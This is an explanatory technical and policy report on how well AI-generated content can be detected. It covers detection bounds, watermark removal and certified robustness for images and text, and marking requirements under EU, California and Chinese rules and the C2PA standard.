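Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use the same bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* but reach a more optimistic conclusion, because the TV between two collections of texts grows with the size of the collections. In the example with a TV of 0.3, the best guess from one sentence is right 65% of the time. If sentences are independent, a majority vote of the guesses from 25 sentences is right about 94% of the time, and a vote of the guesses from 101 sentences about 99.9%.

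Enough independent samples will distinguish any two sources that are not identical. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the sources, so halving the distance quadruples the number of samples. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments with models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, where the AUC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the text became longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with longer texts.

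Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are not independent, and that a teacher cannot ask a student to write many essays for one assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues had already extended their own theorem to some kinds of dependence, though the extension requires more samples. *Who Wrote This?* adds that more text alone does not guarantee that the error approaches zero. For example, if the second half of a document is fixed boilerplate, it adds no evidence about who wrote the first half.

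The two results are compatible and apply to different situations. An investigator with hundreds of posts from a suspected bot account can expect to detect AI text much more reliably than a teacher with one essay, if the AI wrote all the posts. A mixture of human and AI posts would weaken the evidence.

A 2026 theorem addresses what happens when software repeatedly rewrites AI text to resemble a sample of human text. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the TV between the rewritten text and the human sample is at most

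ρ^*q* + (ℓ/(1 − ρ)) · (√*N* + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√*m*.

In this formula, *q* is the number of rounds, each of ℓ rewrites, and ρ is a number below 1, so the first term shrinks by the same factor with every round. The second term depends on the number of human samples, *m*, and the number of possible outcomes, *N*, and does not shrink with more rewriting.

If *N* counted every possible essay, the second term would be far above 1 for any realistic sample. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound would be uninformative. The bound is useful only if the analysis sorts texts into a manageable number of types. The result therefore supports the claim that rewriting can hide coarse statistical differences, but not that it makes whole essays indistinguishable from human ones.

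### Regenerated images

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that invisible watermarks in an image's pixels are vulnerable to a form of regeneration that adds random noise to the image and then rebuilds it with a generative model. In tests on four such watermarks, this method left fewer marks detectable than existing attacks did and gave better picture quality.

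Total variation distance helps explain why. Let Δ be the overall difference between the marked picture and its unmarked version, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If someone adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of both versions, the TV between the results is

2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If σ equals Δ, this is 0.38. Rebuilding the pictures cannot increase the distance, because the generative model receives only the noisy versions. A detector can then flag the rebuilt marked picture at most 38 percentage points more often than the rebuilt unmarked one. More noise lowers this further.

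Δ must be small for a watermark to be invisible, so moderate noise can hide the watermark while leaving enough of the picture for a generative model to rebuild it. The formula limits only what a detector can find. How closely the rebuilt picture resembles the original depends on the model, and fine details such as small text may change.

The theorem does not cover watermarks that alter what a picture shows, such as the arrangement of objects, but keep its general meaning. These changes make Δ large, and noise strong enough to hide them would also destroy much of the picture. Zhao and colleagues suggest such watermarks as a possible defence and recommend that researchers and companies shift their attention to them.

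No comparable proof supports that defence. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* also describes a different regeneration method, by Liu and colleagues, that starts from fresh noise containing no trace of the watermark.

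## Guarantees that can be proved for specified edits

No useful detector can survive every edit, but a designer can prove that a system survives a specified set of them. The strongest proofs cover flips and 90-degree rotations exactly. Proofs for changes to colour values cover only slight ones, and a guarantee against cropping requires a watermark that repeats across the image. No guarantee for text covers translation into another language.

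### Checking every version

Flips and quarter-turns can put a square picture into eight positions, including the original one. Suppose the matching software computes a fingerprint *h* for all eight versions of a query *q* and keeps the smallest distance to a registered picture *r*:

*D*(*q*, *r*) = min *d*(*h*(*gq*), *h*(*r*)),

where *g* runs over the eight edits. If someone uploads a mirrored copy, the software produces the same eight pictures in a different order, so the smallest distance stays the same. The match decision is therefore exactly invariant to these edits, even with a fingerprint as sensitive to mirroring as PDQ.

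The proof works because flips and quarter-turns only move pixels, so no information is lost, and because applying any two of these edits in a row has the same effect as a single edit on the list. If someone also compresses the mirrored copy, the proof covers the flip but not the compression.

An unrelated picture now has eight chances to match by accident. If each comparison falsely matches with probability *p*, the chance of at least one false match is at most 8*p*, even though the eight versions are related. An operator can compensate with a stricter threshold. With the false-match limit unchanged, PDQ's eight variants still raised its detection rate by about five percentage points.

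The software could avoid the extra comparisons by using a fixed rule to keep only one version, such as the one whose code is the smallest binary number. But if compression then changed a single bit, the rule might select a different version and the match would fail.

Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026), in *Beyond Bit Matching*, apply the same idea to VectorMark, a watermark they designed mainly to identify users who combine their copies. VectorMark spreads a 100-bit payload over 1,024 numbers. Its decoder reads both the picture and its mirror image, corrects errors in each reading, and keeps whichever payload better matches its reading. On mirrored pictures, this raised the share of correct payload bits from 50.1%, no better than guessing, to 100%. The average over 30 geometric edits, nine of which included a flip, rose from 82.7% to 97.5%.

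The second reading matters only when the verifier does not know the payload. VectorMark recognised every mirrored picture with a single reading when the verifier knew which key to expect.

Checking every version becomes impractical as the list grows. With 360 angles, 20 sizes and 1,000 crop positions, the software would have to check 7.2 million versions of each query. If *p* is one in ten million, the bound on the chance of a false match would be 72% with only one registered picture. The true angle could also fall between two angles on the list.

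### Rotation, scaling and shifts

*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) notes that geometric edits move a watermark without necessarily weakening it. Software can therefore try to restore the original position before it reads the watermark or computes a fingerprint.

*Normalisation* does this from the picture alone. The software moves the picture's centre of brightness to the middle and turns the direction in which the brightness is most spread out until it is horizontal. The angle θ of that direction satisfies

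tan 2θ = 2μ₁₁/(μ₂₀ − μ₀₂),

where μ₂₀ and μ₀₂ measure the horizontal and vertical spread and μ₁₁ measures how much the two vary together. If someone rotates the picture by seven degrees, θ also changes by seven degrees, and the correction cancels the rotation.

This fails when the brightness is spread almost equally in all directions, because a little noise can then change θ completely. Cropping also causes errors because it moves the centre of brightness. For example, trimming 200 pixels from the left of an evenly lit picture 1,000 pixels wide moves the centre 100 pixels to the right.

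A *synchronisation pattern* gives the detector something more reliable to measure. The designer adds a regular grid whose spacing and angle the detector knows. If the detector finds the grid tilted by seven degrees and 10% too small, it reverses both changes before reading the payload. The measurement must be precise, since an error of half a degree displaces a point 256 pixels from the centre by about two pixels. Synchronisation was the best remedy for rotation in the benchmark of 32 watermarks described earlier, but that is a test result rather than a proof. Editing can also erase the grid, like any other watermark.

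*Fourier–Mellin* methods avoid estimating the angle or scale. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. Moving the picture changes only the positions, so the software keeps only a map of the strengths. Rotating the picture rotates this map, and enlarging the picture by a factor *s* shrinks the map by the same factor.

The software then redraws the map with the angle on one axis and the logarithm of the distance from the centre on the other. A rotation slides the map along the first axis, and an enlargement slides it by log *s* along the second. Another Fourier transform, again keeping only the strengths, removes the effect of both shifts.

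This would be exact for an infinite picture without pixels. A real picture has borders, so rotating it cuts off some corners and leaves gaps to fill, and software has to estimate the brightness between pixels. Discarding the positions of the waves also removes much of the information that distinguishes pictures, which makes false matches more likely.

Nurlanov and colleagues tested a watermark from 2001 that uses this approach. It was detected in 81% of unedited pictures, 4% after a five-degree rotation, and none after a crop that kept 83% of the area. The test may be unfair to the method, because the researchers were comparing it with their own design and it did poorly even on unedited pictures. VectorMark has no such theorem behind it but was trained on rotated pictures. It was detected in at least 99.5% of pictures after every rotation of up to 15 degrees without a flip.

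### Why cropping is different

*CASIAL* (2026) identifies two causes of geometric failure: losing part of the picture and losing alignment. Cropping a picture and then resizing it causes both. Software may be able to restore the alignment, but it cannot recover the part that was cropped out.

No useful watermark detector can be invariant to every crop. If a watermarked picture and an unmarked one of the same height are joined side by side, one crop leaves only the marked picture and another leaves only the unmarked one. A detector whose answer never changed under cropping would have to give both pictures the same answer as the joined one, so it could not tell them apart.

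A designer can still guarantee that the detector finds the watermark in any large enough crop. Suppose the watermark repeats in square tiles *b* pixels wide. Any crop at least 2*b* − 1 pixels wide and high contains a complete tile. With 64-pixel tiles, the minimum is 127 by 127 pixels.

A detector that tries every alignment needs only a 64-by-64-pixel piece of the picture, because a piece that size contains every part of the repeating tile, though possibly in a shifted order. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 alignments to try. If the bits decoded from unmarked pictures behave like fair coin tosses and all 32 bits of a payload must match, the chance of a false match is at most 4,096/2³², or about one in a million. With a 16-bit payload, the bound rises to about 6%.

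Smaller tiles survive smaller crops but leave less room for the payload. A 64×64-pixel tile has 128 pixels for each bit of a 32-bit payload, while a 16×16-pixel tile has eight. The guarantee also assumes that nobody resized or compressed the crop. If the crop has been enlarged, the detector must also search for the scale, which adds chances of a false match.

Learned watermarks have only test results for cropping. After a crop that kept 59% of the area, VectorMark recovered 94% of its payload bits.

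### Bounds on slight changes to colour values

Guarantees are easier to prove when every pixel stays in place. *Spread them Apart* (2025) presents a watermark that stores each bit in a secretly chosen pair of pixels, according to which one is brighter. If two pixels differ by 20 brightness levels, changing each by less than 10 cannot reverse their order. So if three pairs differ by 10, 20 and 30 levels, changing every pixel by less than 10 can flip only the first pair's bit.

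Most current fingerprints and watermark decoders are neural networks, which are too complicated for such a direct calculation. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to imitate an existing hash, using a method that makes the network's output easier to bound. The software follows a range of possible inputs through the network. For example, if an input lies between −1 and 2 and the network doubles it, the result lies between −2 and 4. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the range becomes 0 to 4.

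Repeating this for every step gives a range for each number in the hash. If every hash within those ranges is close enough to the original to match, no permitted edit can prevent the match. In an ordinary network the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything, so Yang and colleagues train their network to keep the ranges narrow.

The network was tested on photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, with every colour value allowed to change by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The software certified 100% of the photographs for this network, compared with 0.01% for a network trained on examples of attacks. If a larger picture is shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels by averaging, a change of at most eight levels anywhere in the larger picture stays within the limit, so the guarantee covers slight brightening and very mild compression.

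The guarantee does not cover a small shift. Suppose a picture 512 pixels wide contains a sharp edge between black and white. Each pixel of the smaller version averages a block eight pixels wide, so moving the edge by one pixel can change that pixel's brightness by an eighth of the full range, or about 32 levels.

Yang and colleagues also certified that hash matching would not confuse different images, but only for 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They certified 95% of the test images, but the verification software could not handle larger networks.

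They have only test results for flips, rotations and crops. Flips were a weakness in a test on explicit images and celebrity portraits, with an AUC of 0.76 for horizontal flips and 0.72 for vertical ones. Checking the eight versions of each query would have removed this weakness.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* can certify almost any existing system without retraining it. The software makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and takes the majority answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for every colour value. If a noisy copy gives the majority answer with probability *p*, no edit smaller than

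*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the majority. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. The size of an edit is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, and *R* is the certified radius.

An edit of size *d* moves the cloud of noisy copies by *d*. If *d* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, the majority's share falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than *R*. With σ = 0.1, *R* is 0.128 for a share of 90% and 0.233 for a share of 99%. The proof makes no assumption about how someone chose the edit or what they knew about the system.

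DualShield, a defence for learned hashes by Sun and colleagues, applies smoothing to match decisions. It can also *harden* a picture by adding a faint pattern before the owner publishes it, so that later copies match more reliably. Across eight hashes, the mean certified radius was 0.252 with smoothing alone and 0.299 with both.

The mean radius for one hash, C-PDQ, rose from 0.1282 to 0.2993, but this is not evidence of a better fingerprint, because C-PDQ matched 100% of unrelated pairs both with and without the defence. Yang and colleagues trained C-PDQ, the PDQ version from the *CertPHash* project, on small images of digits, which may explain its failure on photographs. The result for NeuralHash is more meaningful, because hardening raised its mean radius from 0.1685 to 0.2987 and it matched none of the 2,000 unrelated pairs tested.

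The figure of 0.2993 mostly reflects the number of noisy copies. Sun and colleagues used 5,000 for each certificate. Even if all 5,000 agree, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p* is at least 0.9986, because 0.9986 to the power of 5,000 is about 0.001. With σ = 0.1, the highest radius the test could report is therefore 0.2993, and seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly this value. Using ten times as many copies would raise the maximum only to about 0.36.

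### What a radius of 0.3 covers

DualShield's pictures have 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values on a scale from 0 to 1. One brightness level is a step of 1/255 on that scale, so changing *n* values by one level each is an edit of size √*n*/255. This reaches the certified radius of 0.2993 when *n* is about 5,800, so the certificate covers a one-level change to about 0.7% of the values. If the edit is spread evenly over the whole picture, the radius allows a change of less than a tenth of a level per value, which is too small for an ordinary picture file to record.

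A small shift can be far larger than the certified radius. If a picture contains one vertical edge between black and white, moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes 512 pixels by the full range in all three colours. This edit has size √(512 × 3), or about 39, which is 131 times the certified radius. Even if the two sides of the edge differ by only 10 levels, the size is 1.5, about five times the radius. Cropping and then resizing a picture moves nearly every edge in it.

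The certificate gives a minimum, and the hashes often withstood much larger edits. Attackers with full knowledge of DualShield succeeded in 0.09% of attempts with edits of size 40 and 31% with edits of size 180.

But DualShield's better resistance to tailored pixel changes sometimes came with worse recognition of images after ordinary edits. For the copy-detection network SSCD, it raised the miss rate from 2.0% to 79.3% after a crop that kept 90% of the width and height, and from 1.3% to 69.0% after a two-degree rotation. The increase was much smaller for some other hashes, such as DinoHash, whose miss rate rose from 1.3% to 6.4% after the same crop.

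Hardening also works only for someone who controls a picture before its release. A news agency could use it on new photographs, but a platform cannot harden a banned picture that is already circulating. Smoothing does not have this restriction, but it needs thousands of comparisons per pair, which would take a lot of computation in a large registry.

### Certificates for angles and scales

Smoothing can use random rotations instead of random colour changes. If σ is 10 degrees and 99% of the randomly rotated copies get the same answer, the formula gives a certified range of about 23 degrees in either direction. A rotation of that size changes nearly every pixel, but the certificate can cover it because the guarantee only has to hold for rotations, not for every edit that changes the pixels as much. The same method works for scaling if the noise is added to the logarithm of the scale factor,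 because scaling a picture twice adds the logarithms of the two factors.

The formula assumes that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the total angle. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out that this is not quite true for digital pictures, because software rounds and interpolates with each rotation. They calculate a limit on the resulting error and include it in the guarantee.

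According to *GSmooth* (2022), earlier smoothing methods could certify only simple transformations whose combined effect is easy to calculate, such as shifts and rotations. *General Lipschitz* (2023) extends certification to combinations of such transformations. These methods certify classifiers, but they could in principle also certify fingerprint matching, which is a classification with two possible answers. Sun and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

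### Certified image watermarks

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, smooth a watermark decoder to certify it against both removal and forgery. They decode 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, count the correct bits in each copy, and take the median count. Their watermark has 30 bits, and the detector requires at least 25 to match.

For an edit of size *R*, replacing the median with a lower percentile, Φ(−*R*/σ), gives the worst result that a removal attempt could cause. If *R* equals σ, this is the 16th percentile. The watermark is then safe from any edit of that size if about 84% of the noisy copies have at least 25 correct bits. The 84th percentile gives the corresponding limit for forgery.

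Smoothing also helped with ordinary compression. As Jiang and colleagues compressed images more heavily with JPEG, the original decoder's miss rate rose to 25%, while the smoothed decoder's stayed close to zero. More noise does not always give a better certificate, because too much noise makes the decoder misread the bits. The experiments used images of only 128 by 128 pixels.

An invisible watermark also limits any certificate of this kind. Let Δ again be the distance between a picture's marked and unmarked versions. Suppose the detector must return "marked" for every edit of the marked version smaller than *R*₁, and "unmarked" for every edit of the unmarked version smaller than *R*₂. Then *R*₁ + *R*₂ cannot exceed Δ, because otherwise some picture between the two versions would need both results.

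Nurlanov and colleagues report a picture quality for VectorMark that implies Δ is roughly 8.6 for a 512-by-512 picture. The one-pixel shift of a black-and-white edge had a size of 39. No pixel-distance certificate for a watermark this faint could cover that shift, however good the decoder, so the guarantee has to treat movement separately.

In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) certify a watermark against changes to both colour values and pixel coordinates. They also found that training a watermark to be robust makes it easier to forge. A decoder that can read a faint message through noise can often read it from the added pattern alone, so one marked picture may reveal enough to place its owner's mark on another. Their method adds a training step that reduces this leakage.

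### Edit budgets for text

Guarantees for text usually apply only up to a limit on the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Unigram, a 2023 variant of the green-list watermark, makes such a guarantee easy to calculate. It uses the same green list at every position, so replacing a token reduces the number of green tokens by at most one.

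In the earlier example, 150 of 200 tokens were green, and reaching the threshold of 4 requires 129. The watermark therefore remains detectable after any 21 replacements, about 10% of the text. Insertions and deletions lower the score less, so the guarantee covers any combination of 21 replacements, insertions and deletions. For the ordinary green list, where one replacement can turn two tokens red, it would cover only 10 replacements.

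Unigram's count also ignores word order, so rearranging the same tokens doesn't change the score. But a fixed list is easier for an outsider to learn by comparing word frequencies in marked and unmarked text. A person who happens to repeat a few green words many times may also trigger a false match.

Insertions do more damage to watermarks that hide a sequence of symbols, because one extra word at the beginning moves every later symbol to a new position. Golowich and Moitra proved in 2024 that a watermark can survive insertions, deletions and replacements up to a constant fraction of the text. In their construction, each token points to a position in the hidden code, so an extra word adds one error instead of shifting everything after it. The theorem applies only to text with enough freedom in word choice, and it doesn't establish what percentage of edits the watermark would survive in practice.

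Other guarantees resemble that of the tiled image watermark. Francati and colleagues describe a recent scheme, based on digital signatures, that anyone can verify as long as a short stretch of the text remains unchanged. The scheme suits quotations and excerpts, but a thorough paraphrase may leave no stretch unchanged.

Translation replaces nearly every token, far more than the 21 edits in the example. A better watermark could guarantee detection after more edits, but no useful one could guarantee it after 200 replacements in a 200-token text, because that many can produce any other text of the same length, and the detector would have to flag them all. A guarantee for translation would need to measure changes in meaning instead of words, and the existing watermarks that group words by meaning are supported only by tests, not by proofs.

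### The strongest guarantee for each edit

In the table, "measured only" means the evidence comes from tests, and "none" means a proof rules out a guarantee for the usual kind of watermark.

| Edit | Strongest guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and quarter-turns | Exact | The system checks all eight versions |
| Slight changes to colour values | Certified within a range | Up to 8 levels per value at 64 × 64 pixels, or a radius of about 0.3 at 512 × 512 |
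| Stronger compression, noise or blur | Measured only | |
| Rotation, shifts and scaling | Certified within a range | Mainly for classifiers; most fingerprints and watermarks have only test results |
| Cropping | Certified within a range | Tiled watermarks, down to a minimum size and without other edits; otherwise measured only |
| Screenshots and pictures inside other pictures | Measured only | |
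| Regeneration | None | Applies to invisible watermarks in the pixels |
| Rearranging the same words | Exact | Unigram only |
| Inserting, deleting or replacing words | Certified within a range | Up to the edit budget |
| Paraphrase | Measured only | Certified if the changes stay within the edit budget |
| Translation | None | Applies to guarantees based on edit distance |

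## What marking laws and standards require

None of the laws that require companies to mark AI output sets a minimum detection rate, and neither does the main technical standard for signed metadata. The EU and California require marks that are robust or hard to remove, as far as this is technically feasible. China relies mainly on visible labels and metadata, and bans people from deleting them. The evidence so far suggests that regulators could set minimum detection rates for images that go through routine processing, but not for paraphrased or translated text.

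### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) requires companies that provide AI systems generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their marks and detectors must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment, delayed it until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, so it now covers both new and existing systems.

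In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) defines robustness as the ability to distinguish a provider's AI content from other content after "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". A provider need not use a technique that nobody has developed or put on the market. But feasibility does not depend on an individual provider's resources, so if a better watermark was available, a company presumably cannot defend a weak one by showing that it was unable to build the better one. Providers must also keep up with the state of the art, which means results that the field accepts as good practice, not the latest experiments.

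These definitions leave much for the national authorities that enforce the Act to decide. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that robust marking remains limited, especially for text, and that cost alone does not exempt a provider. It expects each authority's approach to determine how strict the rules are at first.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, turns Article 50(2) into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. Signing does not guarantee compliance, because the authorities still decide whether a company complies (Tech Policy Press, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July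 2026. They include OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*).

Signatories will normally mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that text under 200 tokens is exempt. The watermark signal is weak near that limit, where OpenAI's textGrain missed about a fifth of unedited psychology passages. Signatories may also use fingerprints or keep logs of their output, but these are not sufficient alone.

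The code lists the ordinary edits that marks must survive. Some leave the content in place, such as compression, noise, screenshots and synonym substitution. Others move or rearrange it, including mirroring, cropping, rotation, changes of pitch or speed, paraphrase and "translation cycles". Marks must also survive conversion to physical form and back, as when someone prints and scans a picture or films a screen. Signatories also commit to assessing how well their marks withstand deliberate attacks, including removal and regeneration. These commitments apply only as far as technically feasible.

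The code does not specify the strength of any of these edits. "Cropping" could mean trimming an edge or keeping a quarter of the picture, the same ambiguity that allowed both Meta's claim and Reuters' finding to be accurate. The code also sets no detection rate or false-match rate. Signatories must show "low error rates", which the glossary links to the chance that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. Read literally, this covers only false matches, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. The commitment to test both marked and unmarked content suggests the drafters meant to include misses too.

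Signatories have to meet the requirements with all their layers combined, rather than with each layer separately. This is of limited help because many of the listed edits, such as taking a screenshot or filming a screen, remove the metadata completely, so the watermark has to meet the requirements alone. Plain text has no second layer even before it is edited.

The code and the guidelines together leave a gap for translated text. Under the guidelines, AI translation counts as standard editing and needs no mark, although a paraphrase that changes style, structure and meaning does. Suppose a student has one company's model write an essay in English and another company's model translate it into German. The translation destroys most or all of the first watermark, and the second company has no duty to add its own. The code's commitment to preserve existing marks covers only metadata. The German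 essay can therefore lawfully have no detectable mark, although a translation by Claude would carry Anthropic's watermark anyway.

### California's "extraordinarily difficult to remove"

The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect in August 2026. It requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

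The state soon amended the law with SB 1000, which was enacted on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect and removed the threshold of one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), which analyses the June version of the bill, lists no change to the wording on permanence. That version defines cropping, resizing, colour changes and format conversion as "minor modifications". The definition limits which AI edits a provider's checking tool has to reveal, and does not list edits that a mark must survive.

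In the same analysis, SB 1000's author, Senator Josh Becker, acknowledges that some marks cannot yet withstand attacks, compression, added noise or conversion to another file type. This is a fair description of signed metadata and weaker watermarks, but the better image watermarks survive compression and noise well. They are less resistant to cropping and rotation, which are not among Becker's examples.

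No current mark satisfies California's phrase if it is read literally. Saving a file through a browser can remove metadata, and regeneration provably removes invisible watermarks from pixels. Compliance therefore depends mostly on the qualification about feasibility. A court could take it to require the most durable mark available, or to excuse a company whenever no mark is extraordinarily difficult to remove. The first reading would make the law stricter as watermarks improve.

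The Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's section for providers, who described the EU and California rules as aligned. The rules still differ in what information they require, which could matter a great deal. A watermark can satisfy the basic EU duty by showing only that content came from an AI system. California's disclosure must also convey the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as feasible, either directly or through a link to a permanent website.

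The link lets a watermark carry a short key to a fuller record, but the detector has to read that key exactly. The Watermark Anything Model keeps nearly all its bits after a large crop, but its 32 bits allow only about 4.3 billion keys, far fewer than the more than 100 billion images and videos that Google's tools alone had made by spring 2026. TrustMark's 61-bit payload is long enough, but a large crop destroys it. PixelSeal has 256 bits, but about 17% of them were wrong after a crop to a quarter of the picture's area.

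Error correction could help PixelSeal. If each bit has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the largest share of the bits that can carry a reliable message is

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

For *e* = 0.174 this is about a third, or 85 of the 256 bits. A practical code would carry fewer, but 61 bits might be possible. None of the benchmarks described earlier tested such a design.

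### China's rules and duties to keep marks

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require a visible or audible label on content that might mislead people. Providers must also put a label in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. A national standard sets a minimum size for visible labels on pictures and places them at an edge or corner, where cropping can remove them.

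The measures compensate for fragile labels by placing duties on platforms. A platform must check uploads for the metadata label, tell users what it finds, and write its own record into the file's metadata. If the metadata label is missing but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected AI output. The measures also prohibit maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or providing tools for doing so.

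The EU has no comparable duty; its guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks. Signatories to the code promise not to intentionally strip metadata from content their systems process, to prohibit users from doing so, and not to offer tools for circumventing marks. These promises do not bind independent developers. Bergmann reports that tools for removing watermarks spread widely on the software-sharing site GitHub after Anthropic announced its text watermark.

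The California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853*, a 2025 amendment, will regulate platforms from 1 January 2027. Large platforms will have to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and show users that it is available. As far as technically feasible, they may not knowingly strip this data. Websites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that do not add the required disclosures. Consumer Reports supported the bill and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)*.

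The duty to keep metadata could prevent many of the losses in The Washington Post's test, where none of eight platforms preserved a video's credentials. It is also much easier to meet than a duty to build a more durable watermark. But it will not help with a screenshot, which creates a new file without the metadata.

### How C2PA recovers a stripped record

According to IPTC (2026), C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the EU code's description of signed metadata. C2PA's specification, now at version 2.4, also provides a way to find a record separated from its file. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe the process.

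Before releasing a picture, the publisher embeds a watermark or computes a fingerprint. The publisher stores the method and the resulting value in the signed record and keeps a copy of the record in an online repository. If someone later finds the picture without its metadata, software reads the watermark or recomputes the fingerprint and sends the value to the repository, which returns any record with a matching value.

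The recovered record still contains the exact hash of the original file. An edited copy will not match that hash, and the specification forbids using a soft binding in its place. Only the watermark or fingerprint links the copy to the record, so a false match would attach a genuine record to the wrong picture.

Soft bindings also create a privacy risk because the record contains a fingerprint of the picture. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash fingerprints, so someone who obtains only the record might learn roughly what the picture shows.

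C2PA recommends that publishers choose a method from its public list, which had 44 watermarking methods and 9 fingerprinting methods in September 2026. The specification sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-match rate. A service can therefore follow the standard even if it fails to recover provenance data for nearly all cropped pictures.

### What a regulator could require today

The table compares common edits with the test results and proofs described earlier. Its judgements assume that a regulator would require only what published or commercially available marks can already do.

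| Edit | Realistic requirement today? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image compression, resizing, blur and brightness changes | Yes | Many published watermarks survive them |
| Cropping an image to a quarter of its area | Probably | At least two published watermarks keep most of their bits; others lose everything |
| Rotating an image by a few degrees | Possibly | Many watermarks fail, but newer designs can correct for it |
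| Regenerating an image | No | A proof covers invisible watermarks in the pixels |
| MP3 compression of speech | Yes | AudioSeal kept more than 99% of its bits |
| Changing the pitch or speed of sound | No | AudioSeal failed, as did the fingerprint tested with it |
| Replacing a quarter of the words in a text | No | textGrain's detection rate fell to 17% |
| Translating a text | No | The signal mostly disappears |

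The EU code covers every edit in the table, so several of its commitments currently depend on the exception for what is not feasible. IPTC likewise concludes that no current technology is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable at once. A company whose image watermark fails after a large crop has a weaker case for using this exception, because other companies could point to published watermarks that survive one. An authority would still have to decide whether these recent designs count as accepted good practice.

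The false-match limit should depend on how people will use the detector. A limit of 0.1% might suit a journalist who checks a few pictures and looks for other evidence. If a platform automatically checked 100 million genuine pictures a day, the same limit would allow 100,000 wrong labels, while a limit of one in a million would allow 100.

A limit of 0.1% is also much easier to verify. By Kazempourradi and colleagues' calculation, verifying it requires testing 3,688 unmarked pictures without a false match, while a limit of one in a million would require about 3.7 million. Software could check 3.7 million pictures, but the largest watermark benchmark described earlier used 10,000. A regulator could reasonably start with 0.1% for public checking tools and require a larger test before platforms label content automatically.

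The EU's plan to connect the companies' detectors makes the limit more important. By 2 February 2027, signatories must offer a way to check a file without having to find each company's tool. If a shared service ran 50 detectors on every picture, each with a false-match rate of 0.1%, up to 5% of genuine pictures would match at least one. The limit should therefore apply to the whole service. The code also allows a "signpost", a public mark in the content that identifies the right detector. The service would then not have to run all 50, but the signpost has to survive the same edits as the watermark.

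Under the code, companies currently test their own marking and detection systems, using internal benchmarks until recognised ones emerge. They may involve independent experts, and authorities can request their documentation and access to the systems. This arrangement is weak because a company that chooses which edits to test and how strong to make them can make its watermark look good without reporting anything false.

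An independent laboratory could run the tests without seeing a company's code or secret keys. It would generate content with the public product, edit it and submit it to the detector, then do the same with unmarked content. The EU code makes this practical by giving regulators, journalists and independent researchers free, unlimited use of detectors. Reuters tested 40 pictures, which left an uncertainty range about 30 percentage points wide for Meta's true miss rate. With 1,000 pictures, the range would have been about six points wide.

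### The debate over a published test suite

The code encourages signatories to help create public benchmarks and reference datasets, which the EU's AI Office could endorse. Shared benchmarks would settle what "cropping" means and let authorities in different countries apply the same standard. They would also help companies that want to replace the two layers with a single technique, which the code permits if the technique is at least as robust. There is currently no agreed way to measure robustness.

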